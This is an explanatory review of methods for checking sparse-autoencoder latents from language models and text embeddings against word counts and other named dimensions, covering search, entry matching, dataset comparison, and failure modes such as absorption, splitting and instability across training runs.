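| Method | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| BM25 on words | 0.183 |
| SPLADE-v2 | 0.340 |
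| Latents, 32 per text | 0.343 |
| Latents, 128 per text | 0.368 |
| SimLM's usual scoring | 0.411 |

Here the latents do much better than words, and all the information they contain must have been in the pooled vector. They score below SimLM's own scoring, as expected, because the autoencoder loses part of that vector. Latents from token vectors can beat an encoder's usual scoring because token vectors hold more information than the pooled vector.

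The comparison with words is weakened by the fact that Park and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the same passages that they searched, and chose the constants in their scoring formula using the questions in the table. They also tested two smaller sets of questions that they hadn't used for tuning, though these were about the same passages. On those sets, the 128-latent version had nDCG@10 scores of 0.686 and 0.634, compared with 0.506 and 0.478 for word BM25. So tuning doesn't explain the lead, but it's unclear how large the lead would be on a collection that the autoencoder had never seen.

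Rarity weights matter here too. When Park and colleagues used raw activations and a dot product, the score on the main questions fell from 0.343 to 0.274 with 32 latents and from 0.368 to 0.316 with 128.

They also tested the methods on the 988 questions, out of 6,980, for which word BM25 didn't find the right passage in its top 1,000 results. One is about when a pregnant woman's womb rises, and the right passage uses *uterus* instead. On these questions, the two versions of the latents scored 0.124 and 0.143, and SimLM scored 0.185. Latents can therefore find passages that word BM25 misses, but this test can't show which method is better overall, because it includes only questions on which word BM25 scores zero. The reverse test would take the questions on which the latents fail and count how many word BM25 gets right.

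Another of these questions was "when does the fall start", for which BM25 returned a passage about falling objects. One of the latents that matched the right passage is labeled "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts" and looks like a word detector. The search over latents succeeded because others, for seasons and October weather, were also active.

Park and colleagues also tested whether people could use the latents to recognise a passage. Six graduate students saw descriptions of a passage's latents and their strengths, then tried to pick out that passage from among nine random others. Across 600 passages, they were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

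The accuracy table has no baseline for this task. An obvious one would be a list of the passage's top TF-IDF words. In a published example, the passage gives American incomes and prices in the 1960s, and the strongest latent is "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960". A list such as *1960*, *1969*, *income*, *inflation* would probably identify that passage just as well, because nine random passages from 8.8 million are unlikely to cover a similar topic. The score shows that the descriptions convey what a passage is about, but words might convey it equally well. Choosing the nine distractors from the passages with the most similar TF-IDF vectors would make the test harder, and giving half of the participants words instead of latents would provide the baseline.

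The same people also predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher for a query, given the latents of all three texts. They were right in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the type of pair. This test also lacks a simple baseline, which would measure how often SimLM ranks the passage with the higher BM25 score above the other.

### Matching entries across databases

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, included more of these controls. Their task is to match entries that describe the same thing in different systems, such as *trainstation* in one database and *RailwayStation* in another. They also matched mathematical statements in different proof languages, programs in different programming languages, columns of tables, and terms from medical and multilingual vocabularies. Their method, SAE-IDF, works like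 this:

1. A language model reads each entry together with some context, such as examples of train stations.
2. A sparse autoencoder encodes the model's internal vectors at the entry's own tokens, and the method averages the activations.
3. The method multiplies each latent's average by ln(N/(1 + n)), where N is the number of entries and n is the number on which the latent is active. If the logarithm is negative, the weight is zero.
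4. It ranks the possible matches by cosine.

As with word counts, the cosine can be split into a contribution from each dimension. Two latents, for railroads and stations, account for 93% of the cosine between *trainstation* and *RailwayStation*. The language model's dense vectors rank an entry for automobile engines first and the right entry fifth.

The word-count baseline is generous because, for each task, Yang and colleagues took the best result from word TF-IDF, TF-IDF on strings of three to five letters, and BM25, all computed from the same text that the language model read. They also tested the latents without rarity weights, and a random dictionary with rarity weights. The random dictionary has the same number of directions and the same sparsity as the autoencoder, but its directions are untrained. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank on six of the tasks for the language model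 Gemma-2-9B.

| Task | Counts | Dense vectors | Latents, unweighted | Random dictionary, weighted | Latents, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs: Lean to Isabelle | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.865 | 0.961 |
| Proofs: Lean to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.146 | 0.661 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.468 | 0.454 | 0.449 | 0.417 | 0.464 |
| Databases: YAGO to Wikidata | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.797 | 0.962 |
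| Terms: Chinese to English | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.533 | 0.754 |
| Diseases: NCIT to DOID | 0.779 | 0.701 | 0.696 | 0.692 | 0.817 |

The weighted latents beat the counts on 10 of the 12 measures for which Yang and colleagues report both. Both exceptions concern programs, where the same variable names often appear in each language and exact matching works well. The latents lead by the most on terms in different scripts, which share hardly any strings to count.

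Counts beat the dense vectors on 7 of the 12 measures, including Metamath, where they score 0.615 and the dense vectors score 0.210. The latents' gain on Metamath is less than 0.05 over counts, but it would have looked like 0.45 if the study had compared the latents only with dense vectors.

Both the weights and the learned directions are necessary. Without weights, the latents score below the dense vectors in 15 of 18 comparisons and above them by at most 0.012 in the other three. The random dictionary scores below the dense vectors on every task, even with the same weights as the learned latents. On the Chinese terms, weighted random directions work better than unweighted learned ones.

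The result for the random dictionary is more encouraging than the one from Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly frozen autoencoders scored nearly as well as trained ones on interpretability. The results may differ partly because the two baselines aren't equally random, but the difference is still a reason to compare learned and random directions on a task as well as by how easy they are to label.

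A fair comparison should also correct the dense vectors. Many of them share a common direction that carries no information about the particular entry, and removing it is roughly like ignoring the word *the* when counting words. This raises the dense score on the Chinese terms from 0.650 to 0.760, slightly above the latents, but makes little difference or lowers the score on the programs and proofs. Yang and colleagues also tried stronger corrections, including a form of IDF for dense positions, but these did worse than the latents on most tasks.

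The method reads latents from a general language model at an entry's own tokens, so the latents are not text embeddings in the usual sense. When Yang and colleagues tried a dedicated embedding model of similar size, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it beat the latents on eight measures, mainly for mathematical statements. They suggest that the model may have seen those statements in training, but this is untested.

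### Describing and classifying texts

In search and matching, we can count how often the query's words appear in each document. A researcher who wants to know how two collections differ has no query, so we might expect a large set of learned features to be most useful here. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests latents from the language model Llama 3.3 70B on four tasks of this kind. It represents each document by the highest activation of each latent across the document's tokens. The table shows what it compares the latents with.

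| Task | Compared with | Word counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Describing how datasets differ | Two procedures that use a language model | No |
| Finding features that occur together | A language model, a topic model | Only through the topic model |
| Grouping documents | Dense embeddings, with and without instructions | No |
| Finding documents with a given property | Dense embeddings, BM25 with phrases from a language model | Yes |

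On the last task, Jiang and colleagues report that latents matched or beat all the baselines. The queries describe properties of a text, such as its tone or format, and their words often don't occur in the right documents. For "model stuck in repetitive loop", dense embeddings returned a text about loops, while the latents returned one that kept repeating "de la peur et". BM25 would have the same difficulty as the dense embeddings if it searched only for the query's own words, so a language model supplied up to 20 more phrases. This is a reasonable baseline, and the latents have a real advantage on this task.

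We could also find that looping text by measuring the share of a document's three-word sequences that have already occurred in it, which is close to 100% for a repetitive loop. But somebody has to think of that measure first, whereas the autoencoder already had a latent for repetitive output.

The results on differences between datasets are harder to judge without counts. Jiang and colleagues compared responses from several language models to the same questions, used latents to suggest differences, and had another language model check how often each one occurred. Some of the largest confirmed differences are these:

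- Grok-4 asked for more context, with phrases like "let me know", 46 percentage points more often than the next model.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with an eager reply such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!" 51 points more often.
- GPT-OSS-120B used tables with vertical bars 38 points more often.

All three leave obvious traces in the text. One could list every sequence of one to four words or symbols, compute the share of each model's responses that contain it, and sort by the difference. I expect *let me know*, *Of course!* and the vertical bar would rank near the top. The list would be less likely to reveal that LLaVA-Next was dismissive or sarcastic about 5 points more often than the model it was based on. When reporting such results, it would be useful to separate the differences that also appear in a phrase list from those that appear only in the latents.

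Jiang and colleagues emphasise that latents needed two to eight times fewer tokens than the language-model procedures, but their comparison leaves out phrase counting, which would use no language-model tokens. On datasets with known differences, showing both datasets directly to GPT-5 was also competitive. A judge rated its answers at 0.90 for film genres and 0.78 for tone, compared with 0.75 and 0.80 for the latents.

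The same question applies to the document groups. Dense embeddings grouped film summaries by genre, while the latents grouped them by how they were written. One latent group contained summaries starting with *A* or *An*, and another contained those starting with *The story of*. Counting the first three words of each summary would also find this pattern. Ordinary TF-IDF probably wouldn't, because it ignores word position and gives common words almost no weight. So if one kind of count does poorly, another might still work.

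In another experiment, the latents helped to reveal an odd pattern in the training data of a model called Tulu 3. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a latent for *hope* in the responses, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, even on some programming questions. A language model that searched the same data for correlations missed the pattern. A table of PMI values between prompt words and response words might well have revealed it, since *hope* is otherwise unusual in answers to mathematics problems.

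In classification, a latent can also predict a label for the wrong reason. Jiang and colleagues cite a case from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which a latent predicted whether a person or an AI had written a text. It was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The classifier may have worked well on that dataset, but it could fail on text with different formatting. HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues that uses latents to suggest what predicts a label, is open to the same mistake.

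Named counts are a good way to check whether a latent that seems to detect AI writing is only tracking punctuation or length. We can train a classifier on only punctuation counts and text length. If it predicts the author nearly as well as the latent does, the latent's accuracy is no evidence that it detects anything about AI writing. We can then give all the test texts the same punctuation style and score the latent again. If its accuracy falls to chance, it was relying on punctuation style. If its accuracy stays high, it must be picking up something else, and the next baseline to try is word counts.

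## Where names and latents fail to line up

The embedding may still encode bridges even if no latent matches *bridge* well. An autoencoder can divide a subject in ways that no word corresponds to, and a word count can miss distinctions that a latent makes. Both problems can produce the same match score, so an auditor has to read the passages where the latent and the word disagree to find the cause.

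### One name, several latents

Larger autoencoders tend to have more specialised latents. O'Neill and colleagues compared autoencoders with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, trained on the same astronomy abstracts. They matched each latent to the latent in a smaller autoencoder with the most similar decoder vector. All three autoencoders have a latent for periodicity, but the largest also has narrower ones, such as a latent for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, a type of bright galaxy core. Researchers call this splitting, but not every latent splits. Each autoencoder has just one latent for O-type stars, and the decoder vectors of these matched latents have cosine similarities above 0.98.

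General and specific latents also occur in the same autoencoder. O'Neill and colleagues counted how often pairs of latents were active on the same abstract and linked them into families, with the more frequent latent of each linked pair as the parent. In the smallest astronomy autoencoder, parents and children were active together about 11 times as much as children were with each other. In the largest computer science autoencoder, this ratio was only 1.2, so its families were much less hierarchical.

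The invented match table below shows how such a family might look. It uses the earlier collection in which 120 of 10,000 passages contain *bridge*.

| Latent | Active | Active with *bridge* | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent: large structures | 400 | 118 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Child: bridge repairs | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Child: bridge traffic | 38 | 36 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
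| Child: bridge history | 36 | 34 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Any of the three children | 114 | 108 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The four latents have almost the same F1, and none looks like a good match. Precision and recall show that the parent is too broad and each child too narrow, while the three children together match the word very well.

An auditor can therefore search for small groups of latents as well as single ones. But an autoencoder with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so some will match a word by chance. The search for groups needs the same null comparison and fresh test passages as the search for single latents.

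It is safer to build these groups from shared passages than from similar decoder vectors. The largest astronomy autoencoder had one latent for Lyman break galaxies (LBGs) and another for Lemaitre-Tolman-Bondi (LTB) models of the universe. The closest match to both in a smaller autoencoder was a latent for luminous blue variables (LBVs), a type of star. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the similar acronyms explain this. They also found that a latent for "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a computer science latent for "Subgraphs and their representations". Counting letter strings such as *sub* would be a quick way to test whether spelling is responsible.

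### Gaps in a general latent

Sometimes a latent matches a general property except in one specific case, because a more specialised latent represents that case instead. This effect is called absorption, and Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, credit its study to Chanin and colleagues (2024). First letters are a good example because we know the right answer for every word.

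Suppose the token vector for *bridge* is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1. One direction means "starts with *b*" and the other is specific to the word *bridge*. An autoencoder can rebuild the vector in two ways:

| Solution | Active latents | Total activation | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | "Starts with *b*" at 1, *bridge* at 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Absorbed | *bridge* at 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

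In the absorbed solution, the decoder vector of the *bridge* latent points halfway between the two directions, so it also supplies the first letter. The encoder can keep the letter latent inactive on *bridge* by subtracting the word-specific direction from that latent's score. Both solutions rebuild the vector perfectly, but a penalty on total activation favours the absorbed one. A top-k rule also favours the absorbed solution, because it leaves room for another latent.

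Suppose a collection has 5,000 tokens that start with *b*, including 600 occurrences of *bridge*. The letter latent is active on 4,350 of the 5,000 and on 50 other tokens, for a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.87. These scores are the same whichever *b* words the latent misses. If it is a good latent with some noise spread evenly over the words, it should miss about 78 of the 600 occurrences of *bridge*. If it misses all 600, absorption is a much better explanation.

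To detect absorption, an auditor can sort the missed cases by word and look for another latent that is active on them. In this example, its decoder vector would have a cosine of 0.71 with the letter latent's. The same check works for latents that represent subjects. A latent for bridges might be inactive on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge because that bridge has its own latent. Nearly all the missed passages would then contain *Golden Gate*.

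### A different list after each training run

Even a very good match may hold for only one trained autoencoder. Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, measured how much an especially compact code changes between training runs. Their method turns each text embedding into 16 bits, about six of which are ones. A decoder is trained to rebuild the embedding from these bits, and extra terms in the loss keep every bit in use. A text's profile is its pattern of all 16 bits.

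They trained the model three times on 127,600 news items, each time with a different random seed. To compare the resulting profiles, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The AMI between runs was only 0.35 to 0.36. They then paired the bits of each two runs to make them agree as well as possible, and the average normalised mutual information was 0.163 to 0.173. For two bits that are each active on 37.5% of texts, a score of 0.163 means that about 66% of the texts that activate one also activate the other. (It could also mean that one tends to be active when the other isn't.)

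Larger autoencoders may be more stable than this, since a 16-bit code has to combine many concepts in each bit. When O'Neill and colleagues allowed 16 active latents per text, more than 1,100 of the 3,072 latents in their smallest autoencoder had close matches in both larger ones, with cosines above 0.95. Nearly two-thirds still had no such matches, and the number of matches fell sharply when they allowed more active latents. Bolik and colleagues also cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who argue that sparse autoencoders don't find canonical units, meaning a single correct list of basic features.

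A trained encoder can still be useful if it stays fixed. Iacus and Qi used theirs on 6,000 new texts from the same sources, and 94.6% had a profile already present in the training data. In one group of airline tweets, 71% were negative when one bit was inactive and 39% when it was active. Among the new tweets, the shares were 68% and 40%.

Count vectors make it simple to compare training runs because a word such as *bridge* has the same dimension every time. An auditor could train five autoencoders and report how many have a latent, or small group of latents, that matches the word. Iacus and Qi used word counts to describe a bit in one run. Among sports stories whose other 15 bits were the same, *touchdown* or *quarterback* occurred in 46% of those with the bit active and 2% of the rest. Nobody has published a test of whether such matches recur more reliably than the latents themselves.

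### Labels that the profiles follow, and labels they don't

Iacus and Qi also compared the profiles with existing labels for several collections, training a separate code for each collection. The table gives the AMI between the profiles and the labels, and the balanced accuracy of a classifier that predicts the label from the 16 bits. Balanced accuracy is the average recall over the label's categories.

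| Texts | Label | AMI | Balanced accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tweets | Airline | 0.509 | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Airline tweets | Sentiment | 0.057 | 54.4% | 33.3% |
| Breaking-news tweets | Event | 0.551 | 98.8% | 20% |
| Breaking-news tweets | Rumour or not | 0.066 | 70.0% | 50% |
| Usenet posts | Topic | 0.357 | 49.1% | 5% |
| Reddit comments | Emotion | 0.060 | 20.0% | 3.6% |
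| News titles from two fact-checking collections | Which collection | 0.020 | 89.3% | 50% |

The profiles agree much better with these entities, events and topics than with sentiment or emotion. One likely reason is that airlines and events have names, which tweets about them tend to repeat. A classifier trained on word counts would help test this. Iacus and Qi caution that their comparison doesn't separate the effects of the encoder, the collection and the compression.

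In the last row, the profiles barely match the two fact-checking collections, yet a classifier can tell the collections apart using the same bits. The information is present but spread over many profiles, so poor agreement doesn't show that it is missing.

Sentiment is also easier to see within a single airline. Almost all the airline tweets with the most common profile are about Delta, and they include positive, neutral and negative ones. But when Iacus and Qi compared two groups of tweets whose profiles differed in only one bit, 47% of one group and 81% of the other were negative. They chose this example after looking at the labels, so it shows that such differences exist but not how common they are. It makes sense for an audit to look for matches to *angry* or *terrible* within each subject as well as across the whole collection.

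### Sets of latents that don't add up

In a count-based vector, changing *shovel* to *yellow shovel* adds one to the count for *yellow* and leaves every other count unchanged. If latents worked like this, *yellow shovel* would keep all the latents for *shovel* and add some for *yellow*.

Bolik and colleagues tested this on the internal vectors of language models, not on text embeddings. They took 200 nouns, put each in the sentence "This is a …", and then added up to five adjectives in front of it. At each step, they recorded which latents were active on the noun itself and computed

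$$\text{share lost}=\frac{\text{latents active on the noun alone but not with adjectives}}{\text{latents active on the noun alone}}$$

Adding adjectives to a noun typically deactivated between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents, and the share rose with more adjectives. If *shovel* activates 50 latents, 10 to 30 of them would typically become inactive when adjectives are added.

Some of this loss may be reasonable. For example, a latent for nouns that directly follow *a* should turn off when *yellow* comes between *a* and the noun. Replacing *a* with *the* would show how many latents depend on the preceding word rather than on the shovel.

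Bolik and colleagues examined several other explanations. In the middle layers of their main model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, so the model had represented those features. Most of these scored close to zero on the noun, which suggests that they faded out and nothing in the vector strongly opposed them. Absorption could explain a loss if *yellow shovel* had its own latent, but autoencoders designed to reduce absorption showed similar losses. Interference between latents that aren't quite perpendicular seemed too weak to explain the whole effect.

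The problem is worse for text embeddings, because their autoencoders often use a top-k rule, under which every newly active latent has to displace another. A latent for *bridge* may therefore match the word well in short passages about one subject but miss it in longer passages that cover several. The latent would then have low recall in a match table, and the passages it missed would be longer or more varied than the rest. Calculating recall separately for short and long passages would reveal this pattern, and the scores before the top-k rule is applied would show whether the latent fell just outside the top k.

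Two texts can also share a concept without sharing its latents. Bolik and colleagues measured word similarity by the overlap between the words' sets of active latents. In most of their tests, the best result for recovering human categories such as *bird* was slightly worse with this overlap than with the cosine of the dense vectors. The overlap was almost unrelated to human judgements of how typical each member is, such as whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. A list of shared latents therefore doesn't fully explain why two texts are similar.

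### Quantities spread over several latents

The days of the week have seven separate names, but a model may arrange them in a circle, like the months in the earlier section on geometry. Suppose Monday is at 0 degrees and each following day is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees further around. Four latents pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees can rebuild every day exactly. The latent that points towards Monday activates at 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, and 0 on the other days.

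If all seven days are equally common, this latent matches *Monday* with a recall of 1 but a precision of a third. It is better understood as one coordinate on the circle of days than as a poor detector for Monday. Another autoencoder might have a separate latent for each day. Each would match its word perfectly, but the active latents alone wouldn't show that Tuesday is closer to Monday than to Friday.

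Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways in which an autoencoder can represent such a curve or surface, which they call a manifold:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of latents rebuilds the whole shape, like the four latents in the weekday example.
- **Shattering.** Each latent covers its own part of the shape, with little overlap.
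- **Dilution.** Many latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on internal vectors from the language model Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as days, years, colours and temperatures. On average, rebuilding a concept's shape took many more latents than the shape has dimensions, so they classify the autoencoders as diluted. Many of the latents for calendar years tracked the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

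A search over whole words would work badly for latents for numbers. A latent for years ending in 3 is active on *1903*, *1913* and *1923*, so it matches each word with high recall but low precision. Adding the last digit and the decade as named dimensions would solve this. For temperatures or ages, plotting a latent's activation against the number in the text is more informative than recording whether it is active.

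Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures for finding latents that belong together, using the three most relevant latents for each of days, colours and temperatures. Measuring how often one latent is active when another is active gave clear groups. So did an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents is linked after accounting for how common each latent is and for its links to others. The model also captures negative links, which matter because latents for Monday and Thursday may rarely be active together even though both are days. The similarity of decoder vectors did not recover the groups. The comparison covers only nine latents, and Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping latents after training as an unreliable workaround.

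Their account may also explain some of the differences between training runs. Four perpendicular latents can rebuild a circle whatever their rotation, so one run might have a latent centred on Monday and another might have one centred between Monday and Tuesday. The two lists of latents would look different even though they describe the same circle.

### When the count is at fault

In all of these cases, the named dimension is correct and the latents are awkward. Sometimes a latent correctly detects an idea and the named dimension is at fault. The next table shows how the usual weaknesses of word counts would appear in such cases.

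| Weakness | Latent | Closest name | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Bridges in general | *bridge* | Active on passages with *viaduct* or *overpass* |
| Several meanings | Bridges over something | *bridge* | Inactive on passages about dentistry |
| Negation | Bridges that collapsed | *collapse* | Inactive on "the bridge did not collapse" |
| Word order | Dogs biting people | *bit* | Inactive on "the man bit the dog" |
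| No entry in the list | Sarcasm | None | No word separates active and inactive passages |

Synonyms and translations lower precision, while ambiguity, negation and word order lower recall. Peng and colleagues list a latent for the Byzantine Empire with seven example texts. Only three contain *Byzantine*, two use *Constantinople* and *Byzantium* instead, and two are in French and Spanish. A search for the English word would give this latent low precision even though all seven texts fit its label.

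Precision and recall don't show whether a mismatch is due to the word count or the latent. Suppose 200 passages contain *collapse*, and a latent is active on 170 of them and on nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.85. If the other 30 passages all say that something did not collapse, the latent is more accurate than the count. If all 30 are about the Tay Bridge disaster, which has its own latent, the count is right and the first latent misses 30 passages that describe a collapse.

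Better names can solve part of the problem. Word pairs cover *not collapse*, sense-tagged text separates the meanings of *bridge*, and a group of synonyms can share a single dimension. But a name added after seeing the disagreements needs to be tested on new passages.

### Known names and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues see sparse autoencoders as mainly useful for finding ideas that nobody has thought of, which a fixed list can't contain. They distinguish tasks that start with a concept, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks whose answer is a concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. The answer might also be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that researchers may not have expected to matter for headlines.

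The negative results that Peng and colleagues review all come from tasks that start with a concept. In one evaluation, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on latents did not outperform classifiers trained directly on the model's vectors. In another, with 500 concepts, four other methods, including logistic regression on the model's vectors and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than latents did. Peng and colleagues mention word counts among the methods in the second evaluation but don't say that counts were one of the four, so this isn't evidence that counts beat latents.

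Their explanation for these results is that the latents come from the model's vector and rebuild it imperfectly, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the vector does. Someone who already has labelled examples of a concept has little reason to use an autoencoder first. For a question about clicks, however, an autoencoder has the advantage of supplying thousands of concepts to test, which a classifier would need somebody to provide.

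This argument convincingly describes what the two kinds of task need, but the positive evidence is thinner. Peng and colleagues describe two successes in detail: a method for finding what predicts an outcome, which members of the same team developed, and work on which concepts a language model uses while it writes a poem or adds numbers. They also acknowledge recent cases in which latents did well on known concepts, so the division isn't absolute.

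Even when an autoencoder has proposed the concepts, a fixed list of names can still check many of them. Peng and colleagues give these examples of latents from speeches in the US Congress:

- **"A person named Katie or Kathryn".** Counting the two names would test this label directly, and adding *Kathleen* and *Kate* would show whether it is too narrow.
- **"Phrases emphasizing negation or absence".** Counts of *no*, *not*, *never* and *without* should predict this latent well, provided that the reference includes such common words.
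- **"Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress".** The example speeches use phrases such as "take action" and "kick the can". *Action* and *nothing* would match some of them but would also occur in many speeches that praise Congress.

For the first two latents, a good match would show that the autoencoder had found a word or a small group of words. That could still be a useful discovery, because without the autoencoder somebody would have had to think of counting *Katie*. For the third, counts can show that no single word explains the latent, but they can't confirm the label. To confirm it, people or a language model would have to judge speeches that weren't already selected using the latent.

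### Missing name, messy latent or absent information

A poor match has three possible explanations. The list may lack the right name, the latents may divide the concept awkwardly, or the embedding may not contain the information at all. The right test depends on whether the audit starts from a name or a latent.

An auditor who starts from a name, such as "mentions a bridge", can train one probe on the dense embedding and another on all the latents together, then compare both with the best single latent or small group of latents. In the table, "works" means that the result clearly beats the controls on new passages.

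| Dense embedding | All latents | Small group of latents | Single latent | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Works | The name and the latent match |
| Works | Works | Works | Fails | Splitting, absorption or a graded quantity |
| Works | Works | Fails | Fails | The information is spread over many latents |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Fails | The autoencoder didn't preserve the information |
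| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | The information is absent, or this probe can't read it |

The last row is the hardest to interpret, because a probe can miss information that the embedding contains. One check is to train a probe on the same number of examples for a property of similar frequency that the embedding certainly contains. If 50 passages are enough to learn "mentions a river" but not "mentions a bridge", it is more plausible that the embedding doesn't encode mentions of bridges. Testing a more flexible probe, with a control task, would strengthen the case.

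If the audit starts from a latent that matches no name, there is nothing to probe for yet. The odd-one-out test described earlier can show whether the list is just missing a name, and reading the passages may then suggest one. If people can't pick out the odd passage, the latent may still be part of a group, so the next step is to also show them passages that activate the latents that usually occur with it. For example, a latent centred between Monday and Tuesday is hard to interpret alone but easy to recognise next to the latents for the rest of the week.
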